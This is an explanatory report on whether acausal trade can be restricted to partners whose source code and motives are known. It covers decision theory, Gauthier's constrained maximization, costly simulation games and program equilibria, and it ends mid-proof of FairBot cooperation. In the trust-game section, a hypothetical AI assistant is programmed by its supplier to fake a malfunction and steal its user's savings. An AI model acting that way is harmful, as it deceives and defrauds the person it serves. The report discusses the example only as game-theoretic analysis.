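# Can acausal trade be restricted to partners whose source code and motives are known?

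## What is acausal trade, and what would it mean to restrict it?

Acausal trade is cooperation between two agents that exchange no messages and have no effect on each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person or a computer program. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and it grew out of an old debate over whether two players who cannot communicate ever have a reason to help each other.

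An agent that accepts acausal trade must still decide whom to trade with. A cautious agent might adopt the known-partner restriction, the policy of trading acausally only with agents whose source code and motives it knows. An agent's source code is a full description of how it turns its situation into a choice. Its motives are what it is trying to bring about. Decision theorists represent motives with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it.

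### The prisoner's dilemma and superrationality

*The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Two players each choose, once and in isolation, whether to cooperate or defect. In what this report calls the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who looks only at the effects of the choice will defect, because defecting brings 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Since the other player can reason the same way, both get 1 when they could have had 2 each.

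The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was unhappy with this result and tried the game on twenty friends by letter, as he describes in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). Each was to answer with a single C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If the moves differed, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated, and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen people defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Most of the cooperators disappointed him too. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to list him as a defector.

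Hofstadter had hoped the players would reason as follows. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly will choose the same letter, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. The only possible outcomes are then all C's and all D's. All C's is better, so a reasoner should cooperate. This holds even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who finds a slip in the division and changes 49 to 39 doesn't change the other children's answers, but does have to revise a belief about what they wrote. Hofstadter called people who reason this way superrational. His definition requires them to be rational, to rely on each other to be rational, to rely on each other to rely on it, and so on without end.

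Superrational players don't need to know who the other players are. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers twenty anonymous people a billion dollars, to be won by sending a telegram, but only if nobody else sends one. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none of them do, so the superrational solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number. This gives each player a little under a 2% chance of winning.

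They do need to be sure how the others think, which makes the scheme fragile. The logician Bob Wolf, one of the defectors, put a different case to Hofstadter. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, and each can push a button for a certain $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000; if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. A player who treats the others' choices as independent should refrain only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to refrain (0.89 to the power of 19 is roughly one tenth). A small doubt about the others is therefore a reason to push, and the doubt grows because everyone can see that everyone else has the same reason. Knowing the other players personally doesn't help much. Hofstadter's twenty players were his own friends, and he predicted that the wife in one married couple would cooperate and the husband would defect, but the husband cooperated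 and the wife defected.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle in 1969, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb, that isolates the point in dispute. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yet agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000.

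Three families of theory handle such cases differently. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, treating whatever the act cannot influence as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already made its prediction, so the agent takes both boxes, and in a prisoner's dilemma it defects.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about other people's choices. In Newcomb's problem, taking only one box is excellent news about what is inside that box. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is likewise excellent news about what the other player will do, if that player thinks the same way.

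Logical decision theory is a family of newer theories, chiefly functional and updateless decision theory. An agent who follows one of them chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The agent therefore considers only worlds in which its choice matches a competent prediction of it, and it takes one box.

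Evidential and logical theorists agree about Newcomb's problem, but they disagree in other cases, and this affects who can count as a trading partner. Suppose a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard version of evidential theory, one should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the correlation gives no reason to abstain, because a lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning. So an evidential theorist can in principle trade with any agent whose choices correlate with hers, while a logical theorist wants a partner that runs her decision procedure or at least predicts it.

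Causal decision theorists reject acausal trade, even when the other player is a psychological twin who thinks exactly as the agent does. David Lewis showed that this case is a form of Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with the twin "auspicious but not efficacious", because it is a sign of the twin's cooperation but doesn't cause it. Causal theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers end up rich by saying that Newcomb's problem happens to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares call that question-begging, since the predictor pays people for what they will do, regardless of how they reach the decision.

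Causal theorists can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes up her mind, because the disposition can still affect her prediction. This concession doesn't extend to acausal trade, because an agent who has never had any contact with a partner has had no chance to influence the partner's prediction. A consistent causal theorist would therefore see no acausal trade to restrict, even with complete knowledge of the partner's code. The known-partner restriction matters only to someone who already leans toward one of the other two theories. Professional philosophers remain split (in a 2020 survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one), and new analyses keep appearing, including *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

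### A trade in paperclips and staples

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players want the same thing, money or points, but trading partners usually want different things. *Acausal trade barriers* gives a minimal example with one agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence and another that cares only about the number of staples. The two can never reach each other. Each can make either one item of the kind it values or ten of the kind the other values. This could be because the paperclip agent lives where staples are easy to make, and the staple agent lives where paperclips are.

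| | Staple agent makes 10 paperclips | Staple agent makes 1 staple |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip agent makes 10 staples** | 10 paperclips, 10 staples | 0 paperclips, 11 staples |
| **Paperclip agent makes 1 paperclip** | 11 paperclips, 0 staples | 1 paperclip, 1 staple |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again, with payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the two agents are identical apart from their locations and goals, both know this, and neither is a causal decision theorist. Each can work out that they will choose alike, so only the top left and bottom right outcomes in the table are possible. Ten is better than one, so the paperclip agent spends its resources on staples it does not want. In return it gets ten paperclips, which it will never see. The deal makes sense only for agents whose goals extend beyond what they can observe. Plenty of people have such goals, such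 as the welfare of strangers in countries they will never visit.

Reputation, retaliation and, as a last resort, courts keep ordinary traders honest. Each requires someone to discover the cheating and impose a consequence on the cheat. The paperclip agent can never learn whether the paperclips were made, and it couldn't punish anyone if they weren't. The other agent is in the same position, so neither can deter the other from cheating.

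The trade depends on prediction. The partner responds to what it expects the agent to do in the end, whatever the agent intended earlier. If the agent plans to cooperate but defects at the last moment, hoping its partner has already committed itself, a good enough predictor will have foreseen the change and made staples for itself.

*“Fully” acausal trade* contrasts a copy of oneself in the next room with a copy in the next universe. The copies in adjoining rooms will meet after they have chosen, and thinking about that meeting may well influence their choices. A trade is "fully" acausal only if the agents' futures never interact, and it depends entirely on how well each agent can model the other only in that case.

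### What one can know of a partner

The example assumes that the two agents know the facts about each other. Without that assumption, a trader would need to know that the partner exists and what its source code, motives and situation are. The motives determine what the trader should offer, since ten staples are worthless to an agent that wants thumbtacks. The situation determines what the partner can offer in return. If a paperclip takes as many resources to make as a staple where the staple agent is, that agent can supply only one paperclip, which the paperclip agent could have made itself. Predicting the partner's choice also requires knowing its situation, because source code determines a choice only given the circumstances the agent faces.

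Reading an agent's source code cannot reveal whether the agent exists. Suppose the paperclip agent writes a complete program for a staple-maker. It could work out what the program would do in any circumstances, but it still wouldn't know whether any machine runs it. An agent can also be fairly confident that distant civilisations exist without knowing anything about how their members make decisions.

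An agent can trade without knowing whether its partner exists by weighting the partner by its probability. Say the paperclip agent is certain that a staple-maker of the kind it has written down would choose as it does, and gives a probability p to there being one. Making staples then brings 10p paperclips on average, and making a paperclip for itself brings 1, so the trade is worthwhile if p is greater than one in ten. The staple-maker, if there is one, faces the same calculation about the paperclip agent. But an essay on unusual agents in the series *Acausal trade* points out that an agent cannot inform causally disconnected partners that it exists. A very unusual agent may know all about its partners and still get little from them, because they have no reason to think that anything like it exists.

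A partner that could hand over its source code for inspection would be in contact with the agent, so a partner beyond all contact can be "known" in only three ways. It may be a copy of the agent. It may be a program that the agent has written down for itself and weighted by the probability that it exists. Or it may be something that the agent built before losing touch with it, such as a probe or a successor (an agent that another agent designs or creates and that acts after it). Trading with a copy doesn't require having read any code. A person has never seen a listing of her own decision procedure, but she knows that it will yield the same result for her copy as for her, which is enough for the twin dilemma.

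Restrictions on trade come in degrees. The strictest policy admits only exact copies. A somewhat looser one, which is roughly the known-partner restriction, also admits the agent's own successors and any program whose source code the agent has and can analyse. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate without being copies. A still looser policy admits agents known only to reason in a similar way. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposes cooperating with inhabitants of distant civilisations on that basis. An agent would take their values into account, expecting that they are then more likely to do the same. The proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

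The least restricted form of acausal trade is trade with anyone who might exist. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page about a blog post by Scott Alexander, quotes a commenter who starts from agents who know each other's source code and cooperate, and asks whether it follows that all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should adopt one compromise set of preferences. It does not follow without further argument, because agents in different possible worlds cannot access each other's code.

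The usual definition of acausal trade is fairly permissive. The topic page *Acausal trade* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. An earlier wording required them to predict each other's decisions "sufficiently accurately". Neither version requires the agents to know each other's code or to identify each other in particular, and a trader may have to guess that a suitable partner exists at all. Restricting trade to known partners would therefore exclude some partners whom the definition allows.

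## How well must a partner be known before cooperation pays?

The known-partner restriction has a precursor in moral philosophy. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep a beneficial agreement even when they would gain more by breaking it. He was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees why people should make agreements but not why they should keep them.

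Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. In a prisoner's dilemma, it therefore cooperates with other constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else. It also turns down bargains that are too lopsided. This is already a policy of trading only with known partners, but it requires knowing only how the partner is disposed to act and roughly what each side stands to gain, which doesn't require reading any source code.

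If everyone's disposition were plain to see, constrained maximizers in the standard prisoner's dilemma would get 2 with each other and 1 with everyone else, while straightforward maximizers would get 1 with everyone. Gauthier concedes that people are at best translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Two constrained maximizers may then fail to recognise each other and miss a deal, and a constrained maximizer may mistake a defector for another constrained maximizer.

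### The threshold for translucent agents

A short calculation gives the required accuracy of recognition. Payoffs are scaled from 0 for being exploited to 1 for exploiting a cooperator, with mutual defection worth u' and mutual cooperation worth u'' in between. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them fails to recognise a straightforward maximizer and gets exploited.

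A constrained maximizer can count on u' as a baseline. With probability rp it meets another of its kind and the two cooperate, which adds u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q it meets a defector and is taken in, which costs it the whole u'. Its expected payoff is

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximizer has the same baseline and gains 1 − u' whenever it meets a constrained maximizer and goes unrecognised, so it expects

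u' + rq(1 − u').

The first is larger than the second when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u' / (r(u'' − u')).

Dividing the standard payoffs by 3 gives u'' = 2/3 and u' = 1/3, and the right-hand side shrinks to (r + 1)/r.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | Highest tolerable q if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.1 | 43% |
| 1/2 | 3 | 30% |
| 1/10 | 11 | 8% |
| 1/100 | 101 | 0.9% |

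An agent can benefit from cooperating even with rather poor knowledge of its partner if conditional cooperators are common. For example, an agent that mistakes three in ten defectors for cooperators can still do well in a population that is half cooperators, as long as it recognises nine in ten of its own kind. The same agent would do badly where cooperators are rare, because nearly everyone it meets is a defector. How much an agent needs to know about a partner therefore depends on how likely such partners are to cooperate in the first place.

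When q is zero, the threshold disappears, and constrained maximizers do better than defectors however rare they are, provided they sometimes find each other. This is why reading source code is attractive. But an agent can also bring q down to zero by trusting almost no one, and p/q is then a poor measure of how much it gains. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers who all judge partners loosely, so that p is 90% and q is 20%. With standard payoffs, they average 1.35 and the defectors 1.2. Now suppose they all insist on reading a partner's complete code, which brings q down to zero, but only one pairing in twenty can meet this requirement. Defectors can no longer exploit them, but their average falls to 1.025, while the defectors get exactly 1.

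In acausal trade, r becomes the probability that the partner an agent has in mind is a conditional cooperator, and p and q measure how well each side reasons about the other. But Gauthier's agents profit from their disposition because other people notice it, and nobody can notice an agent they have no contact with. His argument therefore applies to acausal trade only for evidential and logical decision theorists.

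### The critics

Gauthier has to answer the rival argument that other people will cooperate with some fixed probability and that, whatever that probability is, a straightforward maximizer does better by accepting their cooperation without returning it. He replies that the probability isn't fixed, because people who can see an agent's disposition will use it to decide whether to cooperate. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, treats the two arguments as competitors, each meant to settle which disposition is better for transparent agents. He finds faults in the rival argument beyond those Gauthier noticed, but they don't show that Gauthier's own argument succeeds.

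Gauthier's early argument for constrained maximization was too quick. He reasoned that a constrained maximizer can expect more than a straightforward maximizer because only the constrained maximizer has some chance of entering an agreement and carrying it out. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that the expected gains from these agreements must also outweigh the losses from sometimes being exploited. The paper adds a condition that is harder to meet, which is that each player must be able to detect dispositions, and how well each can do so must be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Hofstadter's definition of superrational players contained a similar regress. People who live together might get some way towards common knowledge by watching one another. It is much less clear how two agents who have never been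 in contact could reach it, unless they are copies.

The same paper proposes repeated play as a remedy. If the players meet many times, the threat that everyone will go back to defecting after a single defection can keep them cooperating without any special disposition. Acausal traders cannot use this remedy because neither ever finds out what the other did.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, corrects an omission in the calculation before criticising the argument as a whole. One constrained maximizer may recognise another without being recognised in return, in which case it cooperates and its partner unintentionally exploits it by defecting. Franssen finds the argument defective even after allowing for this. He thinks it fits a single agent joining a population of rule-followers whose behaviour is already settled. When two rational agents face each other and each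 is choosing a disposition, he argues, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

The threshold treats r as a known fact about the population, but if the partner is also deciding what to be, r is the probability that the partner will decide in favour of constraint. Rearranged for standard payoffs, the condition is r > q/(p − q). With p at 90% and q at 10%, each agent should become a constrained maximizer if it thinks the other is more than 12.5% likely to do so. This threshold is low, but if each thinks the other is less likely than that, both remain straightforward maximizers, and neither has made a mistake. Good recognition therefore makes the cooperative outcome stable but doesn't give either agent a reason to expect it.

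Another difficulty is that a transparent agent might reveal either its general disposition or its actual choice. If it reveals only its disposition, the partner may still not know what it will do on this occasion, because constrained maximizers defect whenever they expect defection. If it reveals its choice, so that each agent will cooperate exactly when the other does, then defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 2. A straightforward maximizer would therefore cooperate too, and constraint gives no advantage. An agent that wants to trade only with known partners needs this stronger kind of knowledge, which source code seems more likely to provide than character.

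Philosophers have argued most about the step from having a disposition to acting on it. A shopkeeper may have good reason to become the sort of person who would burn down his own shop sooner than pay extortionists, because they will then leave him alone. If they turn up anyway, it doesn't follow that he has reason to burn it down. Derek Parfit raised objections of this kind. Gauthier answers that the constrained maximizer has adopted a different conception of rational choice, under which keeping the agreement is rational. He doesn't claim that such a person is better at working out which act would benefit them most. Critics reply that a straightforward maximizer would adopt the new conception only because doing so is in his interest at that moment, and they see no reason why that moment should take priority over all later ones. Twenty-five years later, Gauthier stopped describing his view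 as constrained maximization, but he still denied that a rational agent must always take as much as it can get.

Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how people come to internalise the disposition. This objection matters a good deal for a theory of human morality but less for programs, whose disposition is whatever their code does when it runs.

### Players who fear being seen through

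Gauthier asks which disposition an agent should have. We can also ask how visible an agent must be for cooperation to be worthwhile on a particular occasion, when it already intends to cooperate but is considering defecting. Capraro and Halpern (2016) model this decision in *Translucent Players* to explain why people cooperate with strangers in one-off laboratory games. Their player believes that if she switches to defection, the other player will notice with probability α and defect too. She also believes that if the other player notices no switch, he will cooperate with probability β.

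In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player receives b, which is larger than c. Suppose the other player plans to cooperate with probability β and would notice a switch to defection with probability α. A player who goes through with cooperating gets βb − c on average. A player who switches to defecting keeps c, but the other player now cooperates only if she planned to and doesn't notice the switch, so the average is (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is better exactly when αβb > c.

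Subtracting 1 from each of the standard payoffs gives b = 2 and c = 1, so αβ must exceed one half for cooperation to pay. If the other player is sure to cooperate unless she notices a change of plan, she must be more likely than not to notice. If she cooperates only half the time, no degree of visibility is enough. Gauthier's agents can manage in a half-cooperative population because they choose whom to cooperate with, but Capraro and Halpern's player doesn't choose and so wastes cooperation on every partner who was going to defect.

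Adding players can raise or lower the required visibility, depending on the game. Suppose each player can pay into a common pool, and every dollar paid in returns 50 cents to each player. With three players αβ must again exceed one half, but with eleven it need only exceed one tenth, because more people might notice a defection and withhold their own money. In price competition, adding firms raises the requirement, because a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market. If the lowest permitted price is half the highest, cooperation can be rational only if β is at least 50% with two firms and at least 93% with eleven. An agent hoping to trade acausally with many partners would want to know which game its situation resembles.

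The model explains an otherwise odd result that Capraro and Halpern take from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. About 90% of people defect when they know what the other player has done, but only 63% do when they don't know. Once the other player's move is known, it can't change in response to a change of plan, so α drops to zero. This support for translucency is indirect, because nobody has measured α, and Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that an older model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, fits the same patterns in these dilemmas.

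They also concede that the belief is unwarranted in the laboratory, where anonymous players at computers cannot give away their intentions. They suggest that people carry it over from everyday life, where faces and voices reveal intentions. The belief would also be unwarranted for an acausal trader if α measured how much information leaks. But an evidential decision theorist can read α as the extent to which her own change of mind is evidence that a similar reasoner has changed hers. The condition αβb > c then concerns how alike the two agents are.

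### When looking costs something

So far knowledge of the partner has come free. Reading and running another agent's program takes effort, and a partner who knows this can take advantage of it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study the problem in a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant manage it. The supplier, here called Bob, decides how the program will behave. If it works as promised, it earns $50,000, which the two split. Bob can instead have it fake a malfunction and make off with everything. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game looks like this:

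| | Bob's program honours the trust | Bob's program betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, Alice walks away because Bob would gain from betraying her. She can instead simulate Bob's program to learn what it will do, but this reduces her payoff by c. The program's behavior cannot depend on whether it is being simulated. If Alice simulates it, she trusts it only if the simulation shows that it will not betray her.

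Alice's ability to simulate Bob does not end betrayal. If Bob never betrayed anyone, Alice would be wasting her money on simulation and would stop, and then Bob would betray her. Each therefore has to be unpredictable. Suppose Bob betrays with probability d and simulating him costs c, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Trusting blindly is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − c. She is willing to do either only if these are equal, which means d = c/100. If simulation costs $7,000, Bob betrays 7% of the time.

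Alice's behaviour depends on Bob's temptation in the same way. Bob gets 25 for certain if he honours her trust. If he betrays it, he gets 150 when she trusts him blindly and nothing when she simulates him. He is therefore indifferent between honouring and betraying her trust when she trusts him blindly one time in six and simulates him the other five.

| Cost of simulating (c) | Bob betrays | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
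|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

When inspection gets cheaper, Bob betrays Alice less often, but she inspects just as often as before. When it gets more expensive, only Alice loses, because she pays higher fees and Bob betrays her more often. At $20,000, her gain disappears. Changing the reward for honest dealing to 20 each and the gain from betrayal to 100 leaves Bob's betrayal rate at c/100, because that rate depends only on what Alice stands to lose.

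This equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) is not the only one, so the option to simulate makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. When c is $7,000 and Alice expects betrayal at least 72% of the time, simulating isn't worth the fee. She walks away without simulating, and Bob has no reason to betray less often.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem always predicts, so this difficulty doesn't arise there. Kovařík and colleagues note that the philosophical literature usually takes the predictor's behaviour as given. If each prediction uses up resources, the predictor will sometimes skip it, and agents who can work this out will sometimes cheat. An acausal trader has to model a distant partner using computation it could have spent on something else. Some betrayal can therefore remain even between programs that are perfectly readable in principle.

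### When inspection does harm

Inspecting a partner helps most reliably when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for what they call generalised trust games, in which both players would gain if the second player could commit to a move in advance. Given one technical condition on ties, simulation always creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to anything they could reach without simulation, provided the payoff deducted for simulating is small enough.

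In other games, the effects of simulation vary. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in guessing a number that the opponent has picked, only the simulator can benefit. In some other games, simulation can hurt the simulator. In one of their examples, the first player ordinarily gets 2 and the second gets 1. The second would prefer to make a move to which the first player's best reply gives the second 2 and the first only 1. Without simulation, the second has no reason to make that move, because the first player wouldn't see it and adapt. If the first player can simulate the second, the second can make the move and rely on the first player seeing it. The first player then gets only 1, even though simulating was free and voluntary.

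When cooperation depends on a secret, both players can lose if one can cheaply simulate the other. Suppose two people can start a business that will bring each of them 100, after which the second puts her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first won't try to guess the password, because a wrong guess means jail, so both profit. But if he can cheaply simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and never goes into business with him. Trading only with partners whose code is open to inspection would exclude anyone in her position, and might well deter some of the most honest partners, who have something worth stealing. In some games, the players gain only when simulation costs something but is still cheap enough to use.

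### If Bob can toss a coin

In the trust game, Alice learned exactly what Bob's program would do by simulating it. But if a program uses real randomness, its action isn't settled in advance. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider what happens if Alice can learn only the program's probabilities. If the program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal chances, knowing this would not help her.

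In their trust game, Alice and Bob each get 20 if she trusts him and he honours the trust. If he betrays her, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Alice can simulate Bob's program before deciding, which lowers her payoff by 2. Suppose Bob is about to submit a program that always honours the trust. He could do better with one that honours it 99% of the time, since Alice wouldn't walk away over a 1% risk. He can keep lowering the rate. At 85%, Alice's average gain from trusting is 2, which just makes up for simulating. But once she has simulated, she has lost that 2 whether or not she trusts him, so she will still trust any program that gives her an average gain above zero. Bob can therefore go down to 100/120, or about 83%, where her average gain is zero. Alice can foresee that simulating will never make up for the 2 she loses, so she doesn't simulate. That leaves them in the original game, where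 she walks away.

By the same reasoning, this kind of simulation fails in every game where Bob's program sees Alice's move before making its own. Cooperation survives in a modified version that gives Alice a cautious option. She can trust Bob partially, in which case each of them gains 10 if the program is honest and she loses 25 to him if it isn't. The program cannot tell partial trust from full trust. Bob can lower the honesty of his program, but below 75/85, or about 88%, Alice would switch from full to partial trust. The switch would cut his average payoff from about 29 to about 12, so he stops at that threshold.

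In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits the 88% program and occasionally one that always betrays. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating. How often Bob submits the program that always betrays is proportional to the cost of simulation, and with these payoffs it is 8% of the time at a cost of 2. Across both programs, he betrays nearly one time in five. In the plain trust game, he would betray 2% of the time if Alice could foresee his coin tosses. Both still profit, but Bob is much less honest when Alice knows his whole program but can't foresee his coin tosses.

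Randomness can also help. If the business partner's password comes from a source that nobody can predict, simulating her reveals only that every password is equally likely, so her savings are safe. Kovařík and colleagues show that when cooperation depends on privacy, this weaker form of simulation can leave both players better off than perfect prediction would. A distant agent that used true randomness could at best be known in this weaker way, because a copy of its code would not reveal the random outcomes.

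Inspection works in both papers because Alice wants to trust an honest program. Both papers assume that a player who simulates the other then makes the most profitable reply. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, that reply is to defect, even against a cooperator. Simulating Bob would never change Alice's move, so she would have no reason to do it, and Bob, knowing that she will defect in any case, would defect too. The paperclip and staple agents are in the same position, since each would rather make its own item whatever the other makes. For them to trade, each would have to make its cooperation depend on what it finds in the other's code, including how that code responds to its own.

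## What can agents achieve once they can read each other's code?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of making a move. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs a move, and the players receive the ordinary game's payoffs for those moves. A program can therefore base its decision to cooperate on how the other program would respond, which is what the paperclip and staple agents need. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by changing only its own program.

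*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of agents reading each other's code to the 1980s. The game theorist Ken Binmore imagined players who exchange Gödel numbers encoding their complete programs before a game, but he still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and that no defector can exploit. Ariel Rubinstein reached the same solution in 1998, as did Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, who introduced the term "program equilibrium".

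In a program game, the program a player submits affects what the other program does, so even a causal decision theorist can submit one that rewards cooperators. Acausal traders have to work out each other's code for themselves, and results about program games show only how two programs would behave if each had the other's code.

### Cooperating only with copies

The program McAfee and Howard described is now called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who replaces one of them with a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot can compare the opponent's code with its own without outside help, because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

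In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that two CliqueBots will defect if even a comment is added to one of them, although the comment doesn't change how the program runs. They also defect if one is in Python and the other in C++. A CliqueBot could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would first have to find those programs and check that each would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

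CliqueBot follows the strictest policy on acausal trade, which is to trade only with exact copies of itself. Two distant civilisations that adopted this policy would trade only if they had written the same program, character for character.

### How many deals can programs enforce?

Tennenholtz proved that programs can enforce a very wide range of deals by checking for identical code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states his result, known as a folk theorem, which says that a set of payoffs can result from some program equilibrium if and only if the payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can get them on average by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can secure when the others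 try to minimise its payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 1.

Suppose Alice's program cooperates with probability a and Bob's with probability b. Each player gets 1 if neither cooperates. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so Alice gets 1 − a + 2b on average and Bob gets 1 − b + 2a. Both average at least 1 as long as neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

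| Alice cooperates | Bob cooperates | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 100% | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Every row is a program equilibrium. To enforce the outcome in the second row, each program checks that the other has exactly the expected text, plays its part if so, and defects if not. Bob gets 1.5 while Alice gets 2.25, but any other program would get him at most 1.

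The trade in paperclips and staples allows even more lopsided deals. If the staple agent always makes paperclips and the paperclip agent makes staples only one time in five, then on average the paperclip agent gets 10.8 paperclips and the staple agent gets 2 staples, which is still more than the one staple it could make alone.

Reading a partner's code doesn't settle how to divide the gains. An agent can see which terms its partner's program will enforce, but each agent must still choose which terms to write into its own program. If each agent chooses terms that favour itself, the two programs won't match and both will defect. Exact copies in identical positions can settle on an even split, but agents with different goals and resources have no equally obvious answer.

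### Cooperating on proof

An agent can accept more partners if it checks what their code does rather than how it is written. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

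When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This outcome is much less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

Suppose a formal system can prove the following about some statement: "if this statement is provable, then it is true." Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. In symbols, let ⊢ φ mean that Peano arithmetic proves φ, and let □φ be the sentence, within arithmetic, that φ has a proof. Then

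if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

This is surprising because it seems harmless for a system to imply that whatever it proves is true. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If Peano arithmetic could prove the statement "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

Suppose two programmers each write a FairBot. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

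1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof, and FairBot 1 cooperates if B has one. Peano arithmetic can verify this from their code, so ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A.
2. It follows that ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily get a proof of each part, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
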